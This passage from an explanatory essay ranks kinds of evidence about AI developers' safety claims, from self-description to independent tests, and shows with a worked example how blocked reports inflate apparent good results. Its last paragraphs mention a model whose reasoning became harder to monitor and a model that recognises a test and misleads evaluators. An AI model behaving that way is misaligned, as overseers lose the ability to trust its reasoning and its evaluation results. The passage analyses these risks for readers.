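| **1** | Self-description | What the company wants people to expect | Whether it behaves that way |
| **2** | The company's own test reports | Specific results, including bad ones | Results it left out |
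| **3** | Indexes of public documents | How companies compare, and when their promises change | Whether practice matches the documents |
| **4** | Costly decisions | What the company will give up | Why it did so, or whether the danger has gone |
| **5** | Outside tests that need approval to publish | Problems the company is willing to reveal | Whether silence means a good result |
| **6** | Outside tests with freedom to publish bad news | Problems the company might have hidden | Dangers that nobody knows how to test for |

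The gap between the last two rows is wider than it may seem, because evaluators' freedom to publish problems also makes their favorable reviews more believable. Suppose evaluators carry out 100 reviews and find a serious problem in 30. If they can publish freely, readers hear about all 30. If the companies block 20 of those reports, readers hear about only 10 and may assume that the other 90 reviews went well, although 20 of those, or 22 percent, found a serious problem.

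An item can deserve more weight than its row suggests. OpenAI's disclosure that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor was a self-report, but it went against the company's interests. A short outside test with poor access may reveal less than a detailed system card. The costly decisions in the fourth row are evidence of motive more than of safety, so they cannot replace test results.

Even independent evaluators with good access share some of the developer's blind spots. METR and Anthropic both rated the risk from the July models as low, and METR's agreement makes it less likely that Anthropic biased the result in its own favour. But both relied partly on tests and records of how the models had behaved, and a model that recognises a test can mislead an honest evaluator as easily as it can mislead its developer.
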